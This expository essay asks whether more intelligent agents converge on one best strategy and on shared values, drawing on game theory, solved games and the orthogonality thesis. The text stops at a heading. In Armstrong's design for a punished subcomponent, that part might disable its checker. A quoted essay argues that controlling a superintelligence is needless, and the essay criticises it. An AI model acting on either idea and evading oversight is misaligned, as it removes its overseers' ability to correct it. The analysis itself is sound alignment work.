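# Whether there is one best strategy for reality, and whether smarter agents would come to share values and opinions

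## The argument that smarter minds would agree

An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a company, an animal or a computer program. Convergence is the tendency of different agents to become alike in what they do, believe or want. Some people on internet forums argue that intelligence leads to all three kinds of convergence. They treat physical reality as a game with fixed rules and reason that there must be a best way to play it. Smarter players come closer to that best way, so very smart minds should end up acting alike, and eventually thinking and wanting alike. The standard objection is that they assume all the minds have the same goal.

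The dispute goes back at least to 1739, when David Hume separated reason from morality. It has also had practical importance since people began to ask what a machine much smarter than its makers would want.

### Terms

A strategy, or policy, is a rule for what an agent does in every situation it could meet. A shopper's strategy for dinner might be to buy fish if it looks fresh, buy chicken if it doesn't, and cook from the freezer if the shop is shut. The freezer plan is part of the strategy even when the shop is open.

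An agent wants a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal only because it helps achieve a final one. In *General purpose intelligence* (2012), the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong gives the example of people who write long press releases they disagree with because they need money for the things they care about. Writing the press release and earning the salary are both instrumental goals. The employee might want the salary to give a child a secure life, which is closer to a final goal.

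A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how much an agent wants it. Suppose a commuter gives 10 to arriving on time, 6 to arriving ten minutes late and 0 to missing the morning's meeting. The bus is on time half the days and ten minutes late on the others, so its average is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8. The bicycle is on time nine days in ten, but on the tenth it has a puncture and the commuter misses the meeting. Its average is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, so the bicycle is better by this utility function.

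Let U be the utility function, π a strategy, and E[U | π] the average utility an agent can expect from following π, given the rules of the world or the agent's beliefs about them. A strategy π* is optimal, or "best", if E[U | π*] ≥ E[U | π] for every strategy π open to the agent. This means that no other available strategy does better for the stated goal under the stated rules or beliefs.

The last distinction is between opinions and values. Suppose two sisters inherit a house. Both think it would sell for £300,000 and that the roof will last another five years. Those are opinions, or beliefs about how the world is, and a buyer or a roofer could prove them wrong. But one sister would rather have the money, and the other would rather keep the house they grew up in. They differ in their values, or how they rank the outcomes. Part of the dispute is whether a ranking can also be mistaken, in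 the way an estimate of how long a roof will last can.

### The argument in steps

In general form the argument has six steps.

1. Physical reality has fixed rules, and they are the same for every agent.
2. For an agent with a fixed goal, some strategy is best under those rules.
3. Intelligence is skill at finding that strategy.
4. So the more intelligent an agent is, the closer its strategy comes to the best one.
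5. So agents come to resemble one another in strategy as they become more intelligent.
6. So they come to share opinions and values.

Calling reality a game at the first step leaves out where the payoffs come from. *The game* (2018), a blog essay that uses chess as its illustration, gives the standard definition of a game as players, the information and actions available to each player at each decision, and the payoffs for each outcome. Physical law determines which actions are possible and what follows from them, but it contains no payoffs. Nothing in physics corresponds to the chess rule that checkmate wins, so in the game of reality the payoffs have to come from the players. The second step therefore needs the words "for a fixed goal", which are missing by the fifth.

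The third step also depends heavily on what "intelligence" means. Armstrong uses the word as a synonym for efficiency, the ability to achieve goals across varied situations with limited knowledge and resources, and observes that the choice of word changes how the conclusion sounds. Many people find it plausible that all rational beings designed by humans would follow the same morality. Armstrong finds it ridiculous to claim that all "superefficient algorithms" designed by humans would accomplish the same task, though on this definition the two claims are nearly the same. The last step is much easier to accept if intelligence includes good judgement about ends, but anyone who defines it that way has to explain why a machine that is very good at achieving goals must also have that judgement.

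The second and third steps have a formal counterpart in AIXI, an equation that defines an ideal agent. The agent weighs every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, favours the simpler ones and picks the action with the highest expected reward. The Conversation's *To create a super-intelligent machine, start with an equation* describes it as an agent that learns to act optimally in arbitrary unknown environments and as, in a certain sense, the most intelligent system possible. No computer can run AIXI exactly, so researchers build approximations. A commenter on Armstrong's post pointed out that AIXI as defined maximises a reward arriving through its senses, and that it is the best such agent only if one accepts its prior, the probabilities it starts with before it sees any evidence. So the nearest thing mathematicians have to a universal best agent still has a goal and starting beliefs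 built into its definition.

The sixth step concludes that smarter agents would come to share both opinions and values, but the argument supports the claim about opinions better. An agent that wants to act well needs accurate beliefs about the things that affect its plans, and those things are the same for every observer, so there is some reason to expect opinions to converge. The six steps contain no comparable reason to expect shared values.

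### Why it is attractive, and what would follow

Chess is probably the most persuasive example for the argument. Two beginners shown the same position will often choose different moves, while two grandmasters are more likely to choose the same one. In Go, a stronger player evens up the game by giving the weaker one extra stones at the start, and the closer both players are to perfect play, the fewer stones this takes. Similarly, mathematicians from very different countries accept the same proofs, and when two of them disagree about one, the dispute usually ends when somebody finds the gap or shows that there is none. But chess players all want to win and mathematicians all want a valid proof, so these examples show agreement among people who already share an aim. It is natural to suppose that ethics and politics are only harder versions of the same thing, still disputed because nobody is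 yet clever enough, but that assumes people share an aim there too.

If the argument were sound, lasting moral disagreement between able people would be a sign that at least one of them was reasoning badly. If two rival states each built a very capable AI, the two systems would agree with each other. It would also be easier to give AI systems acceptable values, since a developer would need only to make the system intelligent enough and wait. But smart minds could agree with one another without agreeing with present-day humans or treating humans well.

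### Versions in print

Published arguments of this kind differ mostly in how they get from intelligence to values. *The Superwisdom Thesis*, an essay posted online, treats perceiving value as part of intelligence. It claims that reality has optimisation principles that exist whether or not anyone notices them. For example, hexagons divide a surface into equal cells with the least wall, spheres enclose the most volume for their surface area, and dolphins, sharks and ichthyosaurs independently evolved the same streamlined shape. The essay argues that a mind that can detect such patterns in geometry must also detect them in ethics, because pattern recognition cannot be confined to one domain. It concludes that a superintelligence would see that humans are valuable and preserve them, and that attempts to control it are needless and dangerous.

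The geometry is broadly sound, although the essay says hexagons save 15 per cent of the material squares would need, and the true figure is about 7. The problem is the move to ethics. A hexagon is best at a stated job, enclosing area with little wall. The essay gets from there to the value of human beings by adding a criterion, that whatever generates or sustains complex systems is objectively valuable and whatever reduces them to uniformity is not. This criterion is itself a ranking of outcomes, and a mind could know everything about honeycombs and sharks without adopting it. The essay also claims that pattern recognition must carry over from shapes to morals, but the examples it relies on, such as newborns recognising their mother's voice, are irrelevant to that claim.

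*Perhaps the Golden Rule is a Nash Equilibrium assuming Sufficient Intelligence* argues from self-interest instead. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player gains by changing only their own. The essay's strong claim is that the best policy among sufficiently intelligent agents is to treat others as one would like to be treated, and that smarter beings discover this while less intelligent ones do not. As support, it cites the empathy of elephants, dolphins and primates, and people such as Bill Gates who master one pursuit and then turn to others. It then asks, "So just make them smarter and all will be ok?" and answers that intelligence is not enough and the machine must also be self-aware.

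The animals in these examples are all social mammals, which makes them a poor sample of possible minds, and a person who tires of one pursuit may have wanted other things all along. An equilibrium is also weaker than a best strategy, since it means only that no agent gains by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs. More important for this question, the author argues that AI agents which recognise that cooperation maximises their long-term benefit will learn something like the Golden Rule "and thus adopt human values". But an agent that cooperates for its own benefit has acquired an instrumental goal, and the author still needs to show that it has also acquired a value.

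A more abstract version appeared in an online exchange in 2012. One participant held that objective morality is the objectively optimal decision policy. This policy would make full use of Chaitin's omega, a number whose digits encode which computer programs eventually stop, and human minds would be rough approximations of it. Another participant replied that a policy can be optimal only for a specific utility function, and that a different function could make it optimal to cover the universe in paperclips. The first participant then questioned whether a program with a bare goal, such as proving a conjecture about prime numbers, would be an agent in the ordinary sense, and suggested that beliefs and preferences may not be as separable as the theory requires. The second asked whether the usual predictions about such a program would then fail when its goals, its reasoning or its physical surroundings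 became more complex. If one can build a capable system around any goal, one must specify a goal before one can identify the optimal policy.

Another participant offered a friendlier reading, in which wise agents implicitly bargain and all pursue a mixture of everyone's values. *A think tank to investigate the game theory of ethics*, a forum proposal, even describes "one optimal system of ethics" reached by such a compromise.

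*A testable approach to AI value alignment* makes the most limited claim of the group. Its author imagines a superintelligence in the 1800s whose makers align it to the values of the day, so that it permits slavery, a result most readers would not call a success. The author accepts the orthogonality thesis, Nick Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, but argues that some goals describe a property whose details the agent must discover. An AI told to maximise long-term "productivity for humanity" might at first favour forced labour and then learn, by studying what the phrase involves, that it requires respect for people's autonomy. The author proposes testing whether more intelligent systems converge on ethical conclusions when they reason about human value terms, even without moral material in their training data. This is a claim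 about opinions, since the agent's final goal stays the same and only its understanding of that goal improves. The claim also depends on value words referring to facts, which the author states as a condition and does not try to prove.

*Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* distinguishes agreement from goodness by definition. Calling something "Schelling-good" is a prediction that a large class of agents from successful civilisations would call it good if they had to coordinate on one verdict, not a claim that it is good.

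A recent forum thread, *There Is Only One AI*, applies the idea to existing AI systems. The opening post compares them to synchronized pendulums, arguing that they all measure the same thing and so are no more different AIs than the pendulums are different clocks. According to one reply, base models do converge, but working systems stay diverse because their contexts, data and goals differ. The pendulum comparison is less helpful than it looks, because coupled pendulums synchronize by pushing on each other and would do so even if both told the wrong time. *Agents synchronization* describes the same mechanism among agents, which can grow alike by interacting and settle on conventions that are "somewhat arbitrary". Resemblance between clever agents is therefore weak evidence that they have found the best strategy, unless one can rule out that they copied it from each other.

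### Four questions

People who argue about convergence often answer one question with evidence that bears on another, and four of them need separate treatment.

The first question, existence, is whether there is an optimal strategy π* for a given goal and set of rules. The second, uniqueness, is whether there is only one. The fourth step of the argument measures closeness to the best strategy by results, but the fifth measures it by resemblance. If very different strategies could tie for best, agents might get closer to the best possible results without their strategies becoming more alike.

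The third question is whether one strategy could be optimal for two agents with different utility functions, U₁ and U₂. Even a partial yes would be interesting. *Instrumental convergence* argues for one, on the grounds that the best strategies for an enormous variety of goals may look very similar in their intermediate steps.

The fourth is the step from strategy to values. If the agents did all follow one strategy, they might also want the same things, or they might only act the same way.

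## Games with known rules: whether a best strategy exists and whether there is only one

The argument for one best strategy is strongest when every player knows the rules and wants the same thing. Board games come close to this. Their rules are short and public, every player wants to win, and some games, such as chess, involve no chance. If the argument has problems in these games, it is unlikely to do better for agents that have to discover the rules as they go.

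### Working backwards from the end

Ferguson's lecture notes, *Game Theory*, begin with a game in which two players take turns removing one, two or three chips from a pile of 21. Whoever takes the last chip wins.

The game is easiest to analyse from the end. A player who faces one, two or three chips takes them all and wins. A player who faces four has to leave one, two or three, and so loses to a competent opponent. Anyone facing five, six or seven can win by leaving four, and anyone facing eight has to leave five, six or seven and so loses in the same way. The pattern repeats, so the losing numbers are the multiples of four. With 21 chips, the first player should take one and leave 20, and no other first move wins. After that, the first player replies to one chip by taking three, to two by taking two, and to three by taking one.

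The same method works for chess in principle. Begin with the positions in which the game is over and mark each as a win, a draw or a loss for the player whose turn it would be. Then step back one move at a time:

- A position is a win if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
- It is a loss if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
- Otherwise it is a draw.

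The rules of chess end any game that goes on long enough without a capture or a pawn move, so the marks eventually reach the starting position. Therefore either White or Black can force a win, or both can force at least a draw. This is Zermelo's theorem, after the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who published a paper on chess in 1913. It applies to any game that must end, where two players with opposed interests take turns and there is no chance or hidden information.

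Zermelo defined the set of continuations with which White wins whatever Black does, and asked whether that set was empty. Schwalbe and Walker (1997), who translated his paper in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, found that he did not work backwards from the end of the game. He was more interested in how long a win takes, and claimed that if White can force a win, it never takes more moves than there are possible positions. He argued that if the same position occurred twice on the way to a win, White could play from the first occurrence as it did from the second and win sooner. Dénes König objected in 1927 that Black might not repeat the same moves, and László Kalmár soon repaired the proof.

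Zermelo asked whether the value of a position and the best move could be defined mathematically, without relying on psychological notions such as the "perfect player". They can, so the best move in chess does not depend on what strong players agree on. This matters for the argument about smart minds because agreement among strong players can then be evidence of something beyond shared habits.

### What it takes to solve a game

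Zermelo's theorem does not establish which of the three results is the right one for chess, or provide a practical way to find the best moves. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues, 2007) distinguishes three levels of solution. At the weakest level, a game is ultra-weakly solved when somebody has proved the result of perfect play, even if nobody knows how to achieve it. In Hex, for example, the first player can always win, but as of 2007 nobody knew the winning strategy on large boards. At the next level, a game is weakly solved when a strategy is also known that achieves the result from the start of the game.

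A strong solution covers every legal position, including those that arise only after a blunder. The two chess endgames in *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) are strongly solved, because a computer has worked backwards through all their positions.

Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions. Schaeffer's group began work on it in 1989. Their program first evaluated every position with one piece on the board, then every position with two, and so on up to ten, about 39 trillion positions in all. Other programs searched forward from the opening until they reached positions that had already been evaluated. In 2007 the group announced that perfect play leads to a draw and that their program could secure at least a draw with either colour.

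Grandmasters had suspected for decades that checkers was a draw. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared the main lines of their proof with published human analysis, they found only unimportant errors in the analysis. This is good evidence for part of the argument, because very skilled players had come close to the correct view of the game without a proof.

The proof did not settle whether there is only one best strategy, however. Black moves first in checkers and has seven opening moves. The researchers proved that one of them leads to a draw if both sides play perfectly, and that the other six cannot force a win. Since they wanted only the result of perfect play, they did not need to find out which of those six also lead to a draw. The proof also does not always show how to win after an opponent's mistake, so a player could follow it perfectly and still miss a win.

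*Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) found that Othello is a draw too, although it has roughly 10²⁸ possible positions. The checkers paper estimates that chess has between 10⁴⁰ and 10⁵⁰, and *Strongly Solving 2048 4x3* (2025) lists chess and Go among the games that remain unsolved. A best strategy for chess certainly exists, but nobody can yet check whether the strongest programs play one.

### One value, several best strategies

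A game of this kind has only one value. Suppose White could force a win and Black could force a draw. If they played those two strategies against each other, the game would have to end in both a win and a draw, which is impossible.

No similar proof exists for strategies. Tic-tac-toe is a draw under perfect play, and all nine first moves preserve the draw. Even if rotations and reflections count as the same move, a player can open in a corner, on an edge or in the centre. Two perfect players could therefore open differently in every game without either making a mistake.

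Nim shows the same thing with wins instead of draws. Players take turns removing one or more chips from any one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last chip wins. With three heaps of one chip each, all three possible first moves win, because each leaves two single chips. The opponent has to take one of them, and the first player takes the other.

Those three moves are arguably the same move, since the heaps are interchangeable, but a Nim position can also have winning moves that are clearly different. The winning method is to write the heaps in binary and leave an even number of ones in every column. With heaps of 13, 12 and 8, or 1101, 1100 and 1000 in binary, a player can do this by cutting the 13 to 4, the 12 to 5, or the 8 to 1. These moves leave heaps of 4, 12 and 8, or 13, 5 and 8, or 13, 12 and 1, and the rest of the game will be different in each case. Ferguson points out that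 whenever a Nim position can be won, the number of winning moves is odd. Sometimes there is only one, so ties are common in Nim but not universal.

Connect Four, in which two players drop discs into a grid seven columns wide and try to line up four, has a unique best opening. Böck (2025), in *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware*, computed a complete table of results for the game in 47 hours on one processor core. With perfect play, opening in the centre wins, two other openings draw and four lose. After a centre opening, all seven replies lose, so they are equally good for a second player who cares only about the result.

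A more specific goal can break some of these ties. Böck added a search for the fastest win and the slowest loss, and Zermelo counted only the continuations that win soonest or lose latest as "correct". But Zermelo's definition still allowed more than one correct continuation. A player who wants to win quickly also has a slightly different goal from one who just wants to win.

Schwalbe and Walker quote a textbook result that working backwards gives exactly one equilibrium if no player gets the same payoff from any two endings. Chess falls far short of this condition because it has only three results and an enormous number of endings. A defender of the argument could fairly reply that reality has far more than three possible results, so exact ties would be rare for many goals. But an agent with no ties at all would have to care, at least slightly, about every difference between endings.

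Assumptions about the opponent can also decide between equally good strategies. In tic-tac-toe, all openings are equally good against a perfect opponent, but a corner opening is better against a beginner who replies at random. Only one of the eight replies to a corner opening, the centre, lets the second player force a draw, compared with four of the eight replies to a centre or edge opening.

### One agent in a finite world

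Many decisions involve a single agent rather than a contest with one opponent, and the standard model for them is a Markov decision problem. It has a finite list of situations, called states, and a finite list of actions in each. Each action brings a payoff and has known probabilities of leading to each possible next state. *Markov Decision Problems*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a country whose technology is at a high, medium or low level. Each year the country decides whether to invest 2 billion, 1 billion or half a billion dollars. Better technology earns more, and more investment makes the level more likely to rise or stay high.

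Suppose the agent discounts the future, so that a payoff one period later counts only δ times as much, where δ is between 0 and 1. Let V(s) be the most the agent can expect in total when it starts from state s. Then V satisfies this equation:

V(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + δ × Σ q(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) ]

Here r(s, a) is the immediate payoff and q(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads to state s′. The value of a state is the immediate payoff from the best action plus the discounted average value of the next state.

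Only one set of values can satisfy the equation. If δ is 0.9 and two guesses at V differ by at most 100, putting each through the right-hand side gives results that differ by at most 90, then 81 after another round, then 72.9. Any starting guesses therefore converge to the same values. Once the agent has those values, it can choose in each state any action that gives the maximum, and at least one exists because the list of actions is finite. This gives the agent an optimal strategy that depends only on the present state. The country has three technology levels and three investment choices at each, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 strategies that depend only on the present level and don't involve chance, and at least one of them is best.

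For finite worlds, the second step of the argument is a theorem. The equation determines the values, but not which action to choose when two tie for best. A smaller example from the chapter, restated here in terms of a job, illustrates this. A worker earns 5 a month by staying, but can leave at any time, collect 10 in the month of leaving and receive 2 a month after that.

With δ at 0.9, staying forever is worth 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50, and leaving at once is worth 10 + 2 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 28. With δ at 0.5, staying is worth 10 and leaving is worth 12. So a patient worker stays and an impatient one leaves. Their goals differ, because how much someone discounts the future is part of what they want.

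At δ = 5/8, both options are worth 13⅓. Leaving next month, in seven months or in thirty years is also worth 13⅓, since the worker is indifferent every month. An unlimited number of strategies therefore achieve the same optimal value, and two workers with the same wages, the same patience and perfect judgement could leave decades apart.

### When waiting is always better

The theorem depends on the world being finite, or at least well behaved. Suppose an agent may stop on any day, and stopping on day n earns a reward of 1 − 1/n. The reward is 0.5 on day 2, 0.9 on day 10 and 0.99 on day 100. Stopping a day later always earns more, so no stopping day is best, and never stopping earns nothing.

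Discounting does not always remove the problem. *A Counterexample in Discounted Dynamic Programming* (Hordijk and Tijms, 1971) gives a case where the reward for stopping grows just fast enough to cancel the discount. The discounted value of stopping at stage n is again proportional to 1 − 1/n, so no optimal rule exists. The example needs rewards that grow without limit. For problems of this type with discounting and bounded costs and rewards, an optimal rule does exist.

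Agents in this game also don't necessarily become more alike as they improve. Their scores approach the same number, but their stopping days can grow further apart. For example, an agent that stops on day 1,000 collects 0.999, and one that stops on day 1,000,000 collects 0.999999. Their scores differ by less than a thousandth, but they stop 999,000 days apart.

A defender can reply that no physical agent has unlimited days to wait. With a deadline on day 100, the agent should wait until day 100. If each day's delay instead makes the reward worth 10 per cent less, the best day is the fourth. Reality may still have a best strategy for some particular goal, but cases like this show that fixed rules and a fixed goal don't guarantee one, so the second step needs a further assumption about limits on time or reward.

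### The same strategy and different moves

Zermelo's theorem does not cover rock-paper-scissors, because the players move at the same time. Ferguson excludes it from his class of games for that reason. Working backwards fails because neither player can see the other's move before choosing their own.

Suppose an opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays rock half the time, paper a quarter of the time and scissors a quarter of the time. Paper then wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, so it gains on average. A player can exploit any uneven mixture in this way. Choosing each gesture a third of the time breaks even on average against everyone, and it is the only strategy with that guarantee. The game's only Nash equilibrium is for both players to use it.

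Rock-paper-scissors meets almost every condition of the argument that smarter agents would converge. The rules are known, the players have the same kind of goal, and there is one equilibrium strategy, which two clever players could both work out. Yet if both use it, they will make different gestures in two rounds out of three on average. An observer could not tell from a single round that they had the same strategy, and would have to watch many rounds and compare how often each player chose each gesture.

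The equilibrium strategy is also best only as a defence. Against someone who always plays rock, paper wins every round, while randomising breaks even on average. *Strongly Solving 2048 4x3* explains that in larger games with hidden information, the aim is to find strategies near a Nash equilibrium. Such strategies protect a player against a skilled opponent but may not take full advantage of a weak one.

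### How much selection leaves behind

In practice agents rarely find an exact optimum. Learning, competition and deliberate design all favour better strategies to some degree, and poorer ones survive for a while. A simple model of this gives each strategy π a score S(π) and sets its share of the population to

share of π = exp(β × S(π)) / Z

where β measures how strongly selection favours high scores, and Z is the sum of exp(β × S) over all the strategies, so that the shares add up to one. Physicists use a formula of the same form for how particles spread over energy levels. Selection here could mean rivals driving each other out, or one agent searching through its own options and discarding the worse ones.

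Take three strategies with scores of 1.0, 1.0 and 0.9.

| Strength of selection, β | First strategy (1.0) | Second strategy (1.0) | Third strategy (0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 10 | 42% | 42% | 16% |
| 100 | just under 50% | just under 50% | 0.002% |

With no selection (β = 0), the strategies have equal shares of the population. The weaker strategy still has about a sixth of the population at β = 10, but only about one part in 44,000 at β = 100. The two best strategies keep equal shares however large β becomes, because their scores are equal. If intelligence acts like a larger β, smarter agents concentrate on the strategies that tie for best, and they converge on a single strategy only if there is no tie.

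Near-ties are harder to dismiss than exact ties, which may be rare outside simple games, as the defender said earlier. If two strategies score 1 and 0.999, then at β = 100 the weaker one is still about 90 per cent as common as the better one. Removing it almost entirely takes a β of around 10,000. The ratio depends on β multiplied by the gap between the scores, so under any finite amount of selection, strategies with close enough scores remain almost equally common.

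The number of slightly worse strategies also matters. Suppose one strategy scores 1 and a thousand others score 0.95. At β = 100, each of the thousand has less than one per cent of the best strategy's share, but together they make up about 87 per cent of the population. Most agents would then use a strategy slightly worse than the best, and they could be spread across a thousand different ones. At β = 200, the thousand together fall to about 4 per cent.

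Statisticians call the set of nearly best solutions the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Its size depends on how quickly the score falls as you move away from the best strategy. A baker may need the oven within a few degrees of the right temperature, but the loaf hardly changes whether the dough is kneaded for nine minutes or eleven. Competition between bakeries would therefore make their oven temperatures converge long before their kneading times did.

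Near a smooth peak, changing one feature of a strategy by an amount x typically lowers the score by about ½λx², where λ measures how sharply the peak curves. If a loss of up to ε is tolerable, x can be as large as √(2ε/λ). If ε is 0.01, a feature with λ = 2 can vary by 0.1 either way, and a feature with λ = 0.02 can vary by 1. Where λ is zero and the score stays flat, the feature can vary freely even under unlimited selection.

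Some of this variety is trivial. Two neural networks can contain the same units in a different order and respond identically to every input, so they have the same strategy by the definition used here. Variety counts against convergence only when agents act differently and earn the same or nearly the same score. The model also uses fixed scores, an assumption that is false when a strategy's success depends on what its rivals do.

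## Paperclips and diamonds: the same world with different goals

In a Nim game with a single heap of five chips, where whoever takes the last chip wins, the first player should take all five. If the heap and the legal moves stay the same but whoever takes the last chip loses, the first player should take four, forcing the opponent to take the last one.

Each version has exactly one best first move, and that move loses in the other version. Taking four in the ordinary game leaves the opponent the winning chip, and taking five in the reversed game loses at once. A player who knew everything about the heap but not which ending counted as a win could not choose between the two moves.

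But opposite goals do not always require different moves. With heaps of 13, 12 and 8, the same three moves win both the ordinary game and the reversed one. The winning strategies differ only when a move would leave nothing but heaps of one chip. The player should then leave an even number of heaps in the ordinary game and an odd number in the reversed one. Someone who watched only the opening could not tell which game the players were playing.

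### One machine, three agents

Suppose a machine has three settings and runs on one of them each day. Three agents know exactly what each setting makes. One values only paperclips, another values only diamonds, and the third values a diamond as much as three paperclips.

| Setting | Output | Score for paperclips only | Score for diamonds only | Score for paperclips + 3 × diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
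| A | 10 paperclips | **10** | 0 | 10 |
| B | 3 diamonds | 0 | **3** | 9 |
| C | 6 paperclips and 2 diamonds | 6 | 2 | **12** |

The paperclip agent chooses A, the diamond agent chooses B and the mixed agent chooses C. None of them has made a mistake, and nothing in the manual would give any of them a reason to switch.

Better information can even make their strategies less alike. Suppose the manual mistakenly listed 5 paperclips for A and 1 diamond for B. Both agents would then choose C, which gives 6 paperclips and 2 diamonds. Once the publisher corrected the error, the paperclip agent would switch to A and the diamond agent to B. They would agree about the facts before and after the correction, but they would have chosen the same option only because they shared a mistake.

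The numbers in this example are chosen to produce a conflict. If a fourth setting made 10 paperclips and 3 diamonds, all three agents would choose it. But an agent that wanted as few paperclips as possible would still prefer B.

No strategy can be best for every possible goal unless all strategies do equally well. Suppose π* is best for a utility function U and also for −U, which ranks everything the opposite way. Then no strategy scores higher or lower than π* on U, so all strategies have the same score. If an agent's choice of strategy makes a difference to its goal, its best strategy is therefore not best for the opposite goal.

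### "For every goal" and "for all goals at once"

These two statements use nearly the same words:

- For every U there is a π* such that E[U | π*] ≥ E[U | π] for every π.
- There is a π* such that, for every U, E[U | π*] ≥ E[U | π] for every π.

The first means that each goal has a best strategy, which is true of the machine, while the second means that one strategy is best for all goals, which is false. Logicians call the inference from the first to the second a quantifier-shift fallacy, because it changes the order of "for every" and "there is". *Aristotle's Illicit Quantifier Shift* (Green, 2015) illustrates it with a man who hears that all fathers have a child and concludes that all fathers have the same child.

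Philosophers including Elizabeth Anscombe and Peter Geach accused Aristotle of this fallacy. The *Nicomachean Ethics* opens with the claim that every action aims at some good, then describes "the good" as what all things aim at. Green defends Aristotle's opening sentence by reading "the good" as goodness in general, which relates to particular goods as colour does to red. All painted walls have colour, but it doesn't follow that they are all the same colour.

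Someone could similarly defend the idea of one best strategy by saying that every agent should follow the rule "work out what best serves your goal, and do that". This is good advice for all three owners of the machine, but they would still choose A, B and C. They would share a method, but not a goal or a strategy for the machine.

The defender's other option is to argue that intelligence rules out most goals, and that a single strategy might be best for all those that remain. This argument depends on whether intelligence limits what a mind can want.

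### Acting alike for different reasons

Two agents that follow the same strategy may still have different values. Let w be the number of paperclips an agent thinks one diamond is worth. Setting A then scores 10, B scores 3w and C scores 6 + 2w. A is best if w is below 2, C if w is between 2 and 6, and B if w is above 6.

An agent with a w of 3 and an agent with a w of 5 would both choose C every day. An observer could tell them apart only if someone offered them a different choice, such as four paperclips for one diamond. The first agent would accept and the second would refuse.

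The agents' final goals can also have nothing in common. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines an alien who credibly offers humans a million dollars for every paperclip they make. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make many. They would build much the same factories as a mind that wanted paperclips for their own sake, but they would close them when the alien stopped paying.

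Chess players can agree on all the facts and still want opposite things. In an endgame that computers have solved, both players may know that White can force checkmate in twenty moves. If they disagreed about the position, further study would bring their opinions together, but each would still want to win.

### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) set out the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent with more or less any final goal could be intelligent to more or less any degree. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph. If one axis showed intelligence and the other showed final goals, nearly every point would represent a possible agent.

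The words "more or less" allow for some exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid would probably not stay intelligent for long.

Like Armstrong, Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at achieving goals, whatever they are. He illustrates this with a character invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures except those that will fall on a Tuesday. This man would rather have agony next Tuesday than a mild ache next Wednesday. Parfit considered this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, since the man could still be excellent at planning, for example by scheduling painful dental work on Tuesdays. Bostrom also thinks the thesis could be true even if there are moral facts that motivate everyone who fully understands them, because a mind might plan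 superbly without being able to understand those facts.

The thesis is about which agents are possible, not which ones people will build. Bostrom notes that an AI copied from a human brain might inherit human motives, and that a competent designer could give a system a particular goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) says that training a system to be very good at means-ends reasoning does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare. Every advanced AI could turn out to want the same thing because their makers used similar methods, and the thesis would still be true.

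### Armstrong's argument in three stages

Bostrom argues for the thesis only briefly. Armstrong defends a narrower version at length in *General purpose intelligence*. He concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally, so he excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals so complicated that they would cripple the agent, such as one that takes twenty years to check. He argues that highly intelligent agents could exist with more or less any of the remaining goals.

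Armstrong starts with agents that have unlimited computing power. AIXI, the equation for an ideal agent, works with any reward signal, so it could serve any measurable goal. No real computer can run AIXI, so he imagines an agent with AIXI's resources that has to design a smaller agent that can exist in our universe and pursue the same goal as effectively as possible.

He then says a critic would have to believe that there is some goal G that no efficient real-world agent could have. A human society with a million years, huge resources and a strong desire to build such an agent would have to fail. It would also have to fail if the society itself pursued G, because a society can count as an agent too.

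This stage is less conclusive than it looks. An unlimited designer would find the best physically possible agent for G, but that agent would be highly intelligent only if G carried no special handicap, and the critic disputes that there is no such handicap. The example of the society is more helpful. Human societies have pursued many different goals, and it is hard to see what handicap would stop a determined society from pursuing G competently.

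Armstrong next considers AI systems of about human ability. If a program has a separate utility function, a programmer can replace it with another. Many systems have no such component, so he turns to the range of human motives, which includes those of saints, serial killers and "instinctive accountants". He thinks people who could build a human-level AI could probably give it any goal that a human has ever had.

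Armstrong extends the argument beyond human goals by noting that people will do almost anything at gunpoint. A programmer could build both roles, the threatened person and the gunman, into one system. A simple component would check whether the system was making paperclips and punish the rest of the system if it wasn't. The intelligent component would then put all its ability into making paperclips. One could object that it really wants to avoid punishment, and might disable the simple component if it could. Armstrong expects that a humanlike component would soon adopt the imposed goal as its own, as hostages sometimes side with their captors. That is plausible for minds like ours but less certain for others.

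The last stage concerns superhuman AI, where Armstrong thinks the thesis is most open to attack. People would have to reach such a system through some process of design or self-improvement, and that process might be unable to produce certain goals. He separates two claims a critic could make:

- **Incompleteness:** no superintelligence designed by humans could have goals from certain large categories.
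- **Convergence:** all superintelligences designed by humans would have one of a small set of goals, smaller than the present range of human motives.

Incompleteness would be enough to refute the thesis, but the argument that smart minds would share values needs something closer to convergence. Armstrong considers convergence very unlikely because the builders would have their own goals and would not want the system to drift away from those goals. Convergence would require nearly all builders to fail to prevent this drift, even those who knew about it and tried.

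Builders often fail to get what they want from software, but Armstrong asks why their failures would all lead to the same few goals. Bugs and mistakes seem more likely to produce different goals than similar ones.

His best argument involves an Oracle, a superintelligent system that only answers questions about the world. Suppose people connect one to a human-level AI with goal G. The AI asks the Oracle what each plan would lead to and picks the one that best achieves G. Together, the two systems amount to a superintelligent agent with goal G. Anyone who thinks this is impossible has to explain why accurate predictions would be available to agents with some goals but not others.

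Armstrong says he has not proved the thesis for systems people could actually build. He defends the weaker conclusion that high intelligence barely constrains final goals. He also repeats an online commenter's question about how good a chess computer would have to get before it started feeding the hungry.

### A weak form and a strong form

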